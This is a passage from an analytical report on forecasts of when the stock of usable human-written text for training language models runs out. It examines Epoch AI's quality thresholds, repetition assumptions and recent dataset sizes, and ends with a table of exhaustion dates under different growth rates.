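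In this example, the training needed for the same amount of additional learning rises eightfold in about two years. For the same supply of text, a forecast that counts only a single pass over good text puts exhaustion in 2026, while one that counts everything in the table puts it in late 2028. In reality, the training needed would rise more smoothly, since each pass over a text is worth a little less than the one before and web pages don't divide neatly into two groups.

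The total compute required rises less steeply. To get the benefit of 600 trillion good fresh tokens, the developer has to process 2,500 trillion, about four times as many. For a model of the same size, that takes about four times the compute, which is less than one year's growth at the current rate of fivefold a year. Developers might accept this, but they would have less compute left for enlarging the model.

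Developers could also enlarge the model without adding text. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a broader 2024 forecast, estimates that they could use up to 3,000 times the compute this way before the benefit of further scaling fell to a tenth of its usual level. That figure comes from extrapolating the Chinchilla equation far beyond the range of the experiments used to fit it.

Better training methods could make the text last longer. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained larger models on only 200 million tokens of web text and averaged the predictions of several. It estimates that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result, even with unlimited compute. If that saving held for the largest models, it would delay exhaustion by two years, more than the gap between the dates for 10% and 40%. But the experiment used less than a millionth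 of the forecast's 300 trillion tokens.

### The thresholds behind later forecasts

In a footnote, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* applies a fivefold penalty for quality, equivalent to a usable share of 20%, and assumes five epochs of training. The two factors cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 500 trillion tokens. The largest known datasets had about 15 trillion tokens, so developers could enlarge their datasets about 30-fold and their models by the same factor, using about 900 times the compute. Epoch AI assumes fourfold annual growth in compute and expects developers to reach this limit in about five years, or around 2029.

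This date looks slightly too late because of two assumptions. The first is that five epochs count as five times the text, which treats a repeated token as worth as much as a new one. If repeated tokens are worth half as much, the effective stock falls to 300 trillion and the limit comes about ten months earlier. The second is that the 500 trillion tokens are deduplicated. Epoch AI describes them that way, but the original estimate of the indexed web doesn't subtract duplicates.

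Epoch AI supports a usable share of about 20% by noting that FineWeb discarded about 85% of its tokens. The 85% probably includes much more than quality filtering, since the rules that FineWeb's developers applied after deduplication removed only a quarter of the remaining text.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives a stock of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and says that training runs could use all of it before 2030, especially if developers overtrain their models. It doesn't state a threshold, but its range matches the 2024 forecast's range for the effective stock, so it appears to use the same usable share of 10% to 40% and the same allowance for repetition. The report forecasts that images, video and synthetic data will keep training datasets growing after human text runs short.

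Work from 2026 still relies on the 2024 numbers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Villalobos and colleagues for the possibility that text runs out this decade, and gives no new estimate of the stock or the threshold. Mohri and colleagues cite the same forecast for an internet stock of 200 to 500 trillion tokens. An undated forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that there may already be too little text for the computing power available in 2026, but doesn't specify a quality threshold. The commenter isn't confident that text will run out by 2030, because companies might learn to use it more efficiently.

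These publications do not independently confirm an exhaustion date around 2028, because most of them take their estimate of the stock of text, and therefore their quality threshold, from the same calculation.

### Dataset growth since 2024

Newer figures for the growth in demand disagree. *AI in 2030* puts the growth of language datasets at 2.7-fold a year, while Epoch AI's page on dataset sizes gives 3.7-fold. That page lists Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and Qwen3 at 36 trillion in April 2025, a 2.4-fold increase in one year. The 2024 forecast's trend, starting from 10 trillion tokens, would have reached about 32 trillion by April 2025, so demand was close to the forecast.

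Since then, developers of open models have not announced anything much larger. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* (2026) reports more than 20 trillion. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. Moonshot built it on Kimi K2, which it had already trained on about 16 trillion, so the total is about 31 trillion. The forecast's trend would reach almost 130 trillion by December 2026.

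One model in Epoch AI's table exceeds the trend. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is listed at 150 trillion tokens. A smaller model released the same day has only 23 trillion, and the 150 trillion figure looks like it was calculated from estimated compute. Even if that figure is right, it may include many repetitions and much synthetic text.

The table has other problems as a measure of demand for human writing. It gives 9 trillion for Databricks' model DBRX, while Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists 12 trillion tokens. The lower figure has probably been converted into words. The table also gives 6.2 trillion for xAI's Grok-1, whose training tokens the tracker lists as undisclosed. The tracker doesn't give the share of synthetic text for either model.

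The leading companies may be training on far more text than the developers of open models. A compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, would need about 58 trillion tokens. If it were overtrained with five times as many tokens per parameter, it would need about 130 trillion, in line with the forecast's trend. But some of that compute would probably go into reinforcement learning, which needs little human text. Epoch AI cites this shift as a reason to expect slower growth in human-written datasets. It estimates that the reasoning training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-written data, from which the model generated trillions.

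The last table shows the formula's results with the central usable share and repetition factor. The middle column starts from a largest dataset of 36 trillion tokens in April 2025. The right-hand column starts from the same size in December 2026, on the assumption that the largest dataset had not grown by then.

| Annual growth of the largest dataset | Growth continued after April 2025 | Growth resumes in December 2026 |
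|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 2028.0 | 2029.7 |
| 2.7-fold | 2027.7 | 2029.3 |
| 3.7-fold | 2027.1 | 2028.7 |

A pause of about 20 months delays the date by about 21 months at any of these rates, because the stock keeps growing during the pause. Not knowing the size of the leading companies' datasets therefore creates about as much uncertainty as not knowing whether 10% or 40% of the web is usable. Faster growth reduces the effect of the threshold. Raising the usable share from 10% to 40% delays the date by 1.7 years at 2.4-fold growth, 1.5 years at 2.7-fold and 1.1 years at 3.7-fold.
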